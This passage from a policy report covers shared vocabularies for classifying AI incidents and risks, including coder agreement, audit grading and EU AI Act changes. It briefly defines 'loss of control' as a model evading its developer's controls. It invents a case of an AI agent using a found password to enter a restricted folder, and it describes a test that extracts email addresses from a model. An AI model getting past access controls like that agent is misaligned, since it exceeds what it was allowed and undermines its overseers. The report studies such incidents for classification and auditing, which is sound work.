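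```turtle
ex:r041  a skos:Concept ;
    skos:prefLabel  "loss of control (evading controls)"@en ;
    skos:altLabel   "loss of control"@en ;
    skos:scopeNote  "A model evades the controls of its developer or user. Includes cases where people later stop the model."@en ;
    skos:related    ex:r042 .
ex:r042  a skos:Concept ;
    skos:prefLabel  "loss of control (no clear way back)"@en ;
    skos:altLabel   "loss of control"@en ;
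    skos:scopeNote  "AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people have no clear way to regain it."@en .
```

A search for "loss of control" would find both concepts, and a developer would have to cite one of them. If OpenAI cited r041 and a government cited r042, an outsider could see that they disagreed and exactly how. This is better than having two documents that use the same phrase, where readers must discover the difference themselves. History notes could record who proposed each definition and who objected.

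The editor has avoided choosing between the parties by putting a qualifier in both preferred labels. This works well when the parties mainly want to avoid misunderstanding, but badly when each wants the plain term for itself. Congress and the students would hardly have accepted two headings marked "term in federal law" and "term that immigrants prefer", because they were arguing about which name every reader should see.

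The lake is an easier case because both governments mean the same body of water. An exact match between the American and Canadian headings would therefore let a search work across both catalogues. SKOS also allows a single concept with "Lake America" as its preferred label in American English and "Lake Ontario" in Canadian English. Labelling by language couldn't have helped in 2016, because both sides spoke American English.

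Deciding which concept sits above the other is harder than choosing the labels. People could lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems that never evade anything, so r042 doesn't fit under r041 as the most extreme form of evasion. Nor does r041 fit under r042, since developers can stop many models that have evaded a control. The example therefore uses a "related" link, and a search for everything under one concept won't bring in the other.

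The choice of broader headings can become political. One organisation might place "discrimination" under "AI safety", while another places it under "civil rights". SKOS allows both links, but it doesn't record which scheme a "broader" link belongs to. If the two organisations share a concept for discrimination and somebody merges their data, it will appear under both headings. A government that had deliberately kept discrimination out of its safety category would then find it there when searching the merged data. Software can prevent this by keeping each publisher's statements separate, though users then have to choose whose hierarchy to search. An editor could avoid some of these disputes by leaving out a top heading called "AI safety" and starting with narrower categories.

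Someone still has to approve each change, and the choice of publisher affects who can pressure them. Congress funds the Library of Congress, and NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. DPV's community group is more independent of governments, which also have less reason to follow its decisions. Separate vocabularies with mappings between them would let each publisher keep its own preferred labels and hierarchy, as the American and Canadian libraries now do for the lake.

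Even then, anyone who publishes a total has to choose between the definitions. OpenAI and the EU's AI Office could both adopt r041 and r042 without agreeing on what "loss of control" means. If models evaded controls in 30 incidents in a year, and people regained control every time, one annual report could truthfully count 30 cases of loss of control and another could count none.

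## Whether different people file the same case under the same category

A shared identifier makes citations consistent only if people attach it to the same cases. Even if OpenAI and the AI Office both counted only cases under r041, the concept for models that evade controls, their totals could differ. Suppose an AI agent gets into a restricted folder with a password it found in an old file. An analyst at OpenAI might call this a badly configured system, while an official who reads the same report might call it an evasion.

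All four positions on shared categories depend on how often different people file the same case under the same category. A single shared vocabulary would be of little use if its users filed similar cases differently. Mappings between lists pass on filing mistakes, so a scam that a developer wrongly filed under "cyber misuse" would also appear in the regulator's matching category. Legal tests still require investigators to agree on whether a model deceived its developer. The sceptics' case becomes stronger if careful people using the same definition keep disagreeing, and weaker if a clearer rule resolves their disagreement.

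### How to measure agreement

Coder agreement is how often people choose the same category when they classify the same cases independently. A plain percentage can be misleading when one category is very common. If two analysts each picked 90 of 100 incidents at random to file under "misinformation" and filed the remaining 10 under "other", they would still agree on about 82.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

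```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two analysts file the same 100 incidents and agree on 70 of them. The agreement expected by chance for a category is the share of incidents one analyst put there multiplied by the share the other did. For cyber misuse below, that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 incidents.

| Category | First analyst | Second analyst | Agreements expected by chance |
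|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Fraud | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. The analysts achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The two totals for cyber misuse, 50 and 60, are fairly similar even though the analysts filed 30 incidents differently. Disagreements partly cancel out in totals, so a kappa of 0.5 may be tolerable for rough statistics. It is much worse for an auditor checking whether a particular case belongs under the category a company cited.

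On a common scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha coefficient similarly measures agreement among any number of coders, set a stricter standard, under which values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

### How well people agree on AI incidents

The best-known projects publish few scores for how often annotators agree. CSET, a policy research group, applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently and colleagues reviewed the results, but it gives no figure for how often the two agreed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions and examples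 reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experiences.

The volunteers who wrote the AIAAIC taxonomy made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in early 2024. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and Abercrombie and colleagues used the results to find and rewrite unclear definitions. They don't report the scores, and nobody outside the working group took part. Agreement between coders can't be calculated for the MIT repository because one person coded each entry. Slattery and colleagues report that two people agreed on 21 of 23 articles, but those two were deciding which articles to include, not which category a risk belonged to.

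Newer studies give scores. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents involving children by harm and by what went wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test with several taxonomies. Three other studies classified something narrower. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorted what organisations and authorities did after an incident, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted breakdowns of an AI service by root cause, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorted AI failures into six classes.

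| Study | Cases in the test | What two people had to choose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 10 | Severity of each of ten types of harm | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 10 | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Kappa 0.58 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | What went wrong | Alpha 0.67 |
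| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Category of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | 300 | Any of 32 types of response | Kappa 0.76 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | One of four root causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 | One of six classes | Kappa 1.00 |

An engineer who had seen only the definitions and the incident descriptions agreed with the author on all 20 cases. This result deserves some caution because the sample is small. Even if the two would disagree on 14% of such cases in the long run, they would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty.

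The 0.89 comes from engineers who classified technical breakdowns into only four categories. They tested a written rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it before classifying the rest. These are probably the best conditions for any classification, and few people who file public AI incidents have them.

Jiao and colleagues' figures are the most useful guide to a shared risk vocabulary, because their coders worked from public reports and had to judge harms. Their alpha of 0.73 for harm is high enough to support broad patterns but, by Krippendorff's standard, too low for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues treat everything that depends on the 0.67 figure as provisional.

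### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that none of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database covers the whole database in practice, because classifying incidents by hand takes too long. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to classify incidents from their reports. It has classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*

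MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, a page on the tracker's website, says that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. In November 2026 the page still described the article behind this claim as forthcoming. The published evidence so far is the June update, which describes itself as a pilot.

For the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports of ten incidents, at least one from each of MIT's seven risk domains. They classified each incident independently under five taxonomies, using the same instructions as the language model, then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. The team compared eight models' classifications with these labels.

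For severity and the EU risk levels, the team used a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. If one reviewer rates a harm 2 and the other rates it 5, the disagreement counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Even so, the reviewers reached only 0.31 on severity. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity and on MIT's causal and domain taxonomies. The EU risk levels were much harder, and four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict until the team added five clarifications to the instructions. With those clarifications, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

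There are reasons to be careful with this result. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, so nobody knows yet how well the clarifications work on other incidents. The team plans to check this on a separate set of held-back incidents. The pilot also covered only ten types of harm, while the tracker now rates thirteen, including psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children.

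The comparison also favours the models. The reviewers' score measures agreement between their first answers, whereas a model's score measures its agreement with labels that the reviewers had already discussed and corrected. Suppose the two reviewers and the model each independently get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and the corrected labels are always right. The reviewers will agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong), but the model will agree with the corrected labels 80% of the time. The model would therefore seem better than the reviewers, although it is equally accurate.

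### Language models as classifiers

Two other studies avoid this problem by comparing the model with each person's own answers. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, while GPT-5-mini had 0.84 with one and 0.88 with the other. The annotators and the model had the same instructions, but they all worked from lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had already extracted from the articles, so the test left out most of the difficulty of reading a news story.

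In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people and a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge whether incidents fit a narrow description, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them. People's average kappa with one another was 0.68 for chatbot incidents and 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles. The model's average kappa with people was higher, at 0.81 and 0.69. Mengesha and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check because it rests on a few raters and a single run of one small model.

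Models' agreement with people has improved quickly. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people who tagged AI security incidents shared 71% of their tags on average, while ChatGPT's overlap with them was about 55%. By 2026, models matched people on most of the tasks researchers had tried. It seems reasonable to let a good model do the first round of filing, especially when nobody would file the incidents otherwise.

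If a developer, a database and a regulator all used the same model with the same instructions, they would also put most cases in the same category. When the MIT team ran models three times on each incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, but Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. Sharing a model would be an easy way to get consistency, but the meaning of each category would then depend partly on how the model classifies cases. A report would have to name the model and the instructions as well as the category, and changing the model could change the figures.

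Agreement between different models doesn't prove that they are right either. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on 6,639 incidents and treated a unanimous vote as a sign of confidence. But models can share an interpretation that people don't, as they did on a difficult task about astronomy papers in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while two human readers had only 0.17, and every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a person.

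A better model also can't fix a vague category. When two experts' agreement on severity is only 0.31, the instructions don't settle the answer, and somebody has to define "severe" before anyone can judge whether a model rated a case correctly.

### What librarians and medical coders achieve

Professional indexers with a mature thesaurus disagree too. In *Indexing Consistency in MEDLINE*, Funk and Reid (1983) measured consistency on 760 medical articles that the US National Library of Medicine had accidentally indexed twice. They divided the number of terms that both indexers used by the number that at least one used. If one indexer chose A, B and C and the other chose A, B and D, consistency would be 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

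Indexers' agreement averaged 48% for the main subject headings, 61% for the headings that described an article's central subject, and 75% for a short list of routine tags such as "human" or "male". It averaged 34% when they had to match both a heading and its subdivision.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* used the same formula and got 66% for its two annotators. So people who classify AI incidents are not unusually inconsistent, although these annotators chose from 32 categories and the medical indexers from thousands. MEDLINE was very useful with 48% consistency because a searcher who misses an article under one heading can often find it under another. A regulator that counts incidents under a single heading will miss those filed only under other headings.

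Medical coders can disagree widely even when they use the same very detailed vocabulary. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 questions from medical research forms to three commercial coding companies. All three used SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, but their choices showed little agreement even under a generous definition of agreement.

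### What lowers agreement

Jiao and colleagues' coders had the most difficulty separating two pairs of overlapping categories: improper use from malicious use, and breaking the norms of a setting from breaking governance rules. If a student has a chatbot write cruel messages "as a joke", for example, coders could file the case under either improper or malicious use.

Lists that mix causes and harms make this worse. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. With a mixed list, one analyst could file this under "loss of liberty" and another under "unreliable system". Jiao and colleagues avoid that conflict by recording the harm and the failure separately, but the failure is harder to classify. The detector made a mistake, and the school had no step in which a person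 checked the alert before an armed response. The coders had to pick the most direct cause, which may help explain why they agreed less on failures than on harms.

When press reports give few details, coders have to guess. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a harm to the individual child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), experts applying a taxonomy of technical failures marked each annotation as "known" or "potential", and 51% were potential. Better definitions can't supply the missing facts. Developers and regulators should have to guess less than coders working on public databases, since they can look at logs and ask questions.

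The medical indexers' 34% suggests that fine subdivisions also lower agreement. Overall agreement can be high even when people apply one category inconsistently. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the annotators' overall kappa was 0.76, but their kappa for "conflict of interest protections" was only 0.17.

### What raises it, and where SKOS helps

Written instructions can strongly affect whether reviewers choose the same category. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had people and models classify mistakes in the reasoning of language models. With the researchers' original prompt, the models' agreement with the human reviewers was close to chance. When one of the models received the human reviewers' instructions word for word, its kappa with them rose to 0.54 and 0.64, compared with 0.66 between the reviewers themselves. Much of the apparent poor judgement came from the difference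 in instructions. Two organisations that share a category name but write their own guidance could classify the same case differently for the same reason.

The most useful instructions explain how to choose between neighbouring categories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* classifies a regulator's fine as an enforcement action, voluntary compensation as a financial remedy, and court-ordered damages as both a court action and a financial remedy. The annotators did not receive these rules, and their agreement might have been higher than 0.76 if they had. Training helps with judgements that rules don't settle. The three coders in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* disagreed most about harms, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third.

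If a case can have several labels, analysts don't have to pick just one. Both analysts of the school incident could then record the loss of liberty and the unreliable system. But people rarely choose exactly the same set of labels. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the annotators chose identical sets for only 81 of 300 records. Using several labels per case also means that the category totals will add up to more than the number of incidents.

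SKOS supports the written guidance but not the work of applying it:

| Aid to agreement | What SKOS provides |
|---|---|
| Scope notes and worked examples | A property for each |
| Rules for choosing between two categories | Only free text in the notes of each concept |
| Counting at a coarser level | "Broader" links from each subdivision |
| Separating causes from harms | Separate schemes, if the editors create them |
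| Several labels per case | Nothing, since links from cases to concepts lie outside SKOS |
| Marking a label as "known" or "potential" | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Training coders and measuring their agreement | Nothing |

Broader links, which connect each subdomain to its domain, help when analysts disagree only about the subdomain. If one analyst files a case under MIT's subdomain 4.2 (cyberattacks) and another files it under 4.3 (fraud), they still agree that it belongs to domain 4, so a regulator can publish the total for the whole domain. This doesn't work when the analysts choose different domains, as when one files AI-written disinformation under "Misinformation" and the other files it under "Malicious actors & misuse".

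*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* recommends using fewer labels, giving them criteria that people can check, and measuring human kappa before using the labels to judge a model. The publisher of an AI risk vocabulary could follow the same rule by testing each concept on a few dozen real reports before releasing it, and could record the score in a custom property of the concept. Anyone who cited r041 would then know whether independent analysts had usually agreed on which cases belonged there.

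## Whether a citation can still be checked after the vocabulary changes

An agreement score for r041 applies only to the concept's wording at the time of the test, so a later change to the scope note could make the score out of date. Citations have the same problem. An auditor who opens an old report needs to find out which concept it cited, what the concept meant then, who assigned it to the case, and on what evidence.

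Being able to check a citation matters most when somebody has a reason to dispute it. If a developer wrote in 2026 that none of its incidents involved loss of control, a court might ask in 2030 whether that was true. Without the 2026 definition of "loss of control", the court couldn't tell whether the developer had hidden incidents or had reported them correctly under a narrower definition.

### Tools for keeping a history

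SKOS notes help readers check a citation after the vocabulary changes, but the other main tools come from other standards. All of them depend on the publisher using them consistently.

| Tool | What an auditor can learn from it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent web address | Which concept a report cited | General web standards; the publisher has to keep the address working |
| Dated release | The wording in force on a given day | Version and date properties in OWL and Dublin Core; the publisher has to keep the old files |
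| Change and history notes | What the editors altered, and why | SKOS, where both are optional |
| "Replaced by" link | Which concept took over from a retired one | Dublin Core |
| Redirect | Where the publisher now sends readers of an old address | The web server |
| Provenance record | Who assigned a concept, when, and from which evidence | PROV, a W3C standard from 2013 |

A redirect is convenient for ordinary readers but can mislead an auditor, because the browser goes straight to the new page and the auditor may not notice that the concept has changed. A "replaced by" link works better if the publisher keeps the retired concept's page online, because the auditor can then see both definitions.

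PROV describes things (such as an incident report), the activities that use or produce them (such as classifying the incident) and the people or organisations responsible. It can therefore record details that SKOS leaves out, for example that a particular analyst read a particular report on 3 March and chose r041.

The reliability of a permanent address depends on whoever controls it. Golpayegani and colleagues registered AIRO and VAIR with W3ID, a service that redirects permanent addresses to wherever the files currently are, and put copies in the research archive Zenodo. The addresses could therefore keep working if the files moved to another server, and the Zenodo copies would remain if the website were lost. Eticas uses addresses under its own domain, which would stop working if the company closed and nobody kept paying for the domain.

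### From a concept to a grade

Eticas has published a detailed account of how a category in its taxonomy becomes an audit finding. Galdon Clavell and colleagues follow "PII leakage" through five steps:

1. **Concept.** The auditor starts from `pii-leakage` in version 2.0.0 of the taxonomy. The entry lists three mechanisms, or ways in which the risk occurs. A model may disclose data that somebody entered earlier, repeat data it memorised in training, or pass one customer's data to another.
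2. **Test.** For disclosure, the tester gives the model an email address and then tries to get it back. The first version of the test includes no example of a model giving out an address, the second includes one, and the third includes three.
3. **Rate.** The model reveals the address in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials.
4. **Severity.** On a scale from 0 to 5, these rates count as 1, 4 and 5.
5. **Grade.** The highest severity determines the grade, which is E, the worst. Eticas also marks the problem as "systemic" because two of the three results reached severity 3 or more.

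The rates come from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark, and are for GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used them to show how their grading works, so the grade does not indicate how current models would be graded.

They use the highest severity because an average would hide the pattern. The three rates average 45%, but the model resisted the simplest request every time and failed 84% of the time after seeing three examples. A company that expects determined attackers needs to know the higher rate.

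The grade also depends on choices outside the taxonomy. Severity 5 starts at 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, because a user who types in personal data has some idea of the exposure, while people whose data a model memorised may have none. A rate of 40% would therefore be severity 5 for memorisation but lower for disclosure, and an auditor who knew only the concept and the rate could not work out the grade.

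Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first attempt that they expect to refine. If they raised the disclosure threshold from 60% to 90%, the same results would get a better grade. Their system stores the threshold with each result, so a later reader can at least see which rule the auditor applied.

### How "pii-leakage" became a wider concept

In version 3.0.0, Eticas renamed `pii-leakage` to `sensitive-information-leakage` and broadened it to include confidential and proprietary data. It also merged in a separate concept for leaks of confidential information and added a fourth mechanism, in which somebody extracts the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. The old address now redirects to the new concept, according to Galdon Clavell and colleagues.

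Somebody who follows the address in an old audit will therefore find a definition that includes trade secrets, although the auditor tested only for email addresses. The bad grade remains roughly true, because a model that leaks email addresses does leak sensitive information. A good grade would be much more misleading, because the redirect would make a model with an A for `pii-leakage` look as though an auditor had also cleared it for trade secrets. When an editor narrows a concept, a bad grade can mislead instead, because it may rest on problems that the new definition leaves out.

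Totals have the same problem. If a company recorded 40 cases in 2025 under the old concept and 60 in 2027 under the new one, nobody could tell from those figures whether leaks had become more common.

To account for changes in the vocabulary, Galdon Clavell and colleagues attach version 2.0.0 to the finding and require auditors to record the version in every audit. They also say auditors can present an old finding to a new audience years later in the taxonomy's "stable terms". That works only if the version number stays with the finding and the reader can still look up that version's definition.

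The second condition is harder to meet. Eticas has retired 33 of its 134 concepts (one category, seven sub-groups and 25 subcategories). According to its guide to version 1.4.0, retired concepts are kept in a restricted part of the site, so an outsider could follow a redirect to the replacement but be unable to open the entry the auditor used. For `pii-leakage`, the published account describes the old mechanisms in enough detail to understand the finding, but most of the other retired concepts have no such account.

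Eticas's version numbers follow a common software convention, but they are a poor guide to changes of meaning. The first number changes for structural breaks that affect identifiers, the second for new categories or mappings, and the last for refined definitions. A rewritten definition might move the taxonomy only from 1.4.0 to 1.4.1, although it could matter more to an auditor than a new category would. Eticas has also promised since version 1.0 to keep addresses stable. This should keep links working, but it doesn't guarantee that the linked page will keep the same meaning.

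Version numbers can also explain why a category is missing from a report. Eticas added "Agentic AI" internally in version 1.1 and made it public in 1.2. If an audit under version 1.0 has no findings about AI agents, the reason may only be that the taxonomy had no category for them.

### The layers that Eticas keeps private

For most findings, an outsider couldn't repeat the five steps at all:

| What an outsider would need | PII example | Other findings |
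|---|---|---|
| Current definition | Public | Public for 32 of the 70 subcategories |
| Mechanisms | Public | Public for one other example, on bias against protected groups |
| Tests and severity thresholds | Public | Private |
| Results | From a public benchmark | Private when they come from a client's audit |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that one complete example is enough for others to build a similar system, and that publishing more thresholds would give away the company's expertise without strengthening the argument. One example can probably show how the method works, but checking a particular grade requires the thresholds for that risk. If a company announced a B for fairness and cited the public concept, its customers could look up what "fairness" covers but not what a system must do to earn a B.

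They also say that two auditors who tested the same mechanism in different ways could compare their findings. Outsiders can compare those findings only if they know the mechanism's identifier, and Eticas has published mechanism identifiers for only two subcategories.

A developer could still use the open taxonomy without access to the private layers, by citing the public concepts and publishing its own tests. A regulator that relies on Eticas's grades should ask for the thresholds and results behind them, even if it has to keep that information confidential.

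### VAIR and the changing AI Act

A vocabulary based on a law has to change when the law does. Golpayegani and colleagues revised VAIR as the EU AI Act went through seven versions. They recorded every change in the project's GitHub history but did not publish a separate release for each version of the Act. They wanted the first stable release to match the final law, not to document how the law developed.

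That was reasonable for people who wanted to comply with the final Act, but it makes early uses of the vocabulary hard to check. The team's first articles on AIRO and VAIR came out before the Act was final, so some readers probably worked with definitions that later changed. GitHub stores the date and exact content of each saved change, so an expert could reconstruct the wording if they knew when somebody had used VAIR. A report that cited only "VAIR" would not give them that date.

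AIRO first used a 2009 ISO guide to define its risk terms. When ISO replaced the guide in 2022, AIRO's developers updated the source links but didn't need to change the ontology's design.

When legislators changed the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, the VAIR team deliberately kept the purposes that had been dropped, so old citations of them still work. But a reader could wrongly assume that the Act still lists these purposes as high-risk. A history note on each one would prevent this mistake.

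In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act again. Its changes affect existing records in several ways:

| Part of the Act | Change | Effect on older records |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety component" | Narrower account of what counts as a safety function | Same name, different meaning |
| Prohibited practices | Two additions, for AI that creates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | An earlier list of prohibitions is incomplete |
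| Article 10(5) | Removed, with a wider version in the new Article 4a | Citation of a paragraph no longer in force |
| High-risk duties | Later start | Same category, but the duties begin later |

The change to "safety component" is the easiest to miss. The original definition didn't explain what a safety function was, and legislators feared that too many systems would count as high-risk. Under the new text, a component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only shortens lift waiting times would now normally fall outside the definition, unless its failure could endanger people.

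In the February 2026 edition of DPV's AI Act vocabulary, Golpayegani defines `SafetyComponent` with the earlier wording. The concept's identifier contains no version number, so if a company cites only the identifier, readers can't tell which definition it used. DPV solves this by giving each release its own address and publishing a list of changes. If a record also cites release 2.3, readers can still find the definition it used after the editors update it.

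Links to Article 10(5) are harder to update. The article allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Eticas still listed Article 10(5) as one of its main links for privacy in the July 2026 paper on version 3.0.0. Replacing it with Article 4a would keep the link working, but, as with `pii-leakage`, an old record would then point to something broader than its author cited.

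The European Union kept the existing numbering when it amended the law. Legislators inserted the new prohibitions as points (ba) and (bb), so the ban on social scoring is still point (c). They also left the deleted paragraph's number unused, so the next paragraph is still Article 10(6). Citations of other provisions therefore still lead to the right place, and readers can check the dated amendment to see what happened to the missing paragraph. Vocabulary editors could follow the same rule by never reusing a retired identifier for another concept.

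A category's legal effect can depend on the date even when its text stays the same. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the duties for high-risk systems were postponed by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for the products in Annex I. A record that a system is "high-risk" therefore doesn't show whether its provider already had to meet those duties.

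The regulation also added an Annex XIV, which lists codes for types of AI system. Authorities will use the codes to record which systems an outside assessment body is competent to check. The Commission may add codes, withdraw them or move them to another category. The codes classify systems rather than risks, but they will need the same care, because moving a code would change the totals for both the old and new categories.

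### Addresses for other organisations' categories

An editor who links to somebody else's list also needs an address for each category on it. An earlier data file from Eticas links to 14 outside frameworks. For 11 of them, including those of NIST, ISO, the OECD and IBM, Eticas created the addresses under its own domain. Eticas, not NIST, therefore controls the address for NIST's "data privacy".

NIST, the OECD and ISO publish identifiers for whole documents. NIST AI 600-1 has a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), the OECD's AI principles are numbered OECD/LEGAL/0449, and ISO's standard is ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Individual parts often have printed numbers, such as ISO's control A.5.2. A person can look up "A.5.2 in the 2023 edition", but a mapping needs a web address for the control itself. IBM, by contrast, publishes its AI Risk Atlas as data, and linking to IBM's own entries would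 be safer where they exist.

Creating addresses for someone else's categories is reasonable when there is no alternative, but the Eticas file shows what can go wrong:

- **Two addresses for one category.** NIST's "data privacy" appears as both `nist-600:4` and `nist-600:data-privacy`. Eticas links its main privacy category to one and its data protection sub-group to the other, so a search for either address misses half of the links.
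- **One address for several categories.** Eticas combines NIST's areas for violent content, CBRN and obscene content under `nist-600:dangerous-content`. Nobody can use this address to cite CBRN alone.
- **Several preferred labels.** `nist-600:harmful-bias` has four preferred labels in English, which breaks the SKOS limit of one per language.

Other mappers may create more identifiers for "data privacy", which would split the records just as the two identifiers for "AI deployer" in AIRO and DPV do. NIST could also revise the category without any of the mappers noticing.

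The file has no version number, date or change notes. It is evidently an older release, because it links to 14 frameworks, the same number as version 1.4.0, while version 3.0.0 has 18. Readers shouldn't have to count frameworks to find this out. Eticas may have fixed some of these problems since, but someone with a copy of the old file couldn't tell from it what had changed.

A better entry for an outside category would name the organisation that created the address and link to the original document, giving its edition and section number. If NIST later published its own address for the category, Eticas could add an exact match to it and keep the old address for existing citations.

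### A minimal citation record

Developers could answer the auditor's questions by recording six fields, without adopting a large documentation system. The invented record below concerns the AI agent that used an old password to get into a restricted folder.

| Field | Example | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `ex:r041` | Which meaning of "loss of control" the analyst chose |
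| Version | 2.1.0 | Which scope note applied |
| Date | 3 March 2027 | What the analyst could have known, and which law was in force |
| Assigner | Analyst 14, the developer's safety team | Whom to ask, and whether that person was independent |
| Evidence | Agent's activity log for 1 March, lines 210–260 | Whether the record fits what happened |
| Reason | "The agent used a password nobody had given it to get past an access control." | How the analyst applied the scope note |

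People are most likely to leave out the reason field, because it takes thought to write. It is also the most useful field in a dispute, since an official who believed the folder was badly configured could see exactly which judgement to challenge, and wouldn't have to wonder whether the developer had used a different definition.

The version field works only if the publisher keeps version 2.1.0 available, preferably in an archive that somebody else runs. The evidence may have to stay private, since an activity log can contain passwords and customers' data. In that case the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. A regulator that obtained the log years later could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to check that nobody had changed the file since publication.

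## What drug safety and cybersecurity show about adoption

The California and EU report forms don't require AI developers to cite a category from a shared vocabulary, so developers have little reason to keep a citation record. Drug companies, by contrast, must code each suspected side effect they report using a shared dictionary, and all the codes in a report must come from the same version of the dictionary. Software companies also cite shared identifiers for flaws in their products. Both systems date from 1999, so they are old enough to show why people adopt a common vocabulary and what can go wrong afterwards.

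### A dictionary that regulators helped to design

The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) is a controlled vocabulary for the symptoms, diagnoses and test results in reports about medicines. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules, developed it to overcome the limits of earlier terminologies. Much of the credit belongs to Susan Wood, a director at the UK's medicines regulator who chaired the working group, according to *The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* (Brown, Wood and Wood, 1999).

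MedDRA's first release came out in March 1999, and regulators in the US, the EU and Japan adopted it as a standard. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who tell this history in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, all work for the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which maintains MedDRA, so they know it well but have an interest in its reputation. Regulators helped develop the vocabulary that they later required, whereas none of the listed contributors to DPV's AI extensions works for a regulator.

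MedDRA has five levels. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* uses the example of a patient who feels "queasy":

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| Lowest level term | Queasy |

In MedDRA, the person coding the report picks only the lowest-level term, and software fills in the higher-level ones. "Queasy" would probably be an alternative label for nausea in a SKOS vocabulary, but MedDRA gives it its own code, which keeps the record close to what the patient said.

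A preferred term can belong to several of the 27 system organ classes, but the MSSO makes one of them primary. Statisticians can count each reaction once under its primary class, which avoids the double counting that several "broader" links can cause in SKOS. For searches that cut across classes, the MSSO publishes standardised queries, each a ready-made set of terms for one medical problem. Researchers used the query for blood clots to help find cases of a clotting disorder after some COVID-19 vaccines.

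MedDRA's hierarchy is fairly rough. According to LIMSWiki, an online reference work for laboratories, MedDRA was not developed as a formal classification, and a level can be more detailed in one class than in another. Regulators have worked with it for over 25 years anyway, so an AI vocabulary probably doesn't need a perfect hierarchy before people can use it.

The MSSO is stricter about codes. It never reuses one, according to HL7, a standards body for health data. It may rearrange the hierarchy in the March release (23.0, for example), but in the September release (23.1) it only adds, moves or modifies terms at the two lowest levels. An auditor can tell from the version number whether the upper levels might have changed.

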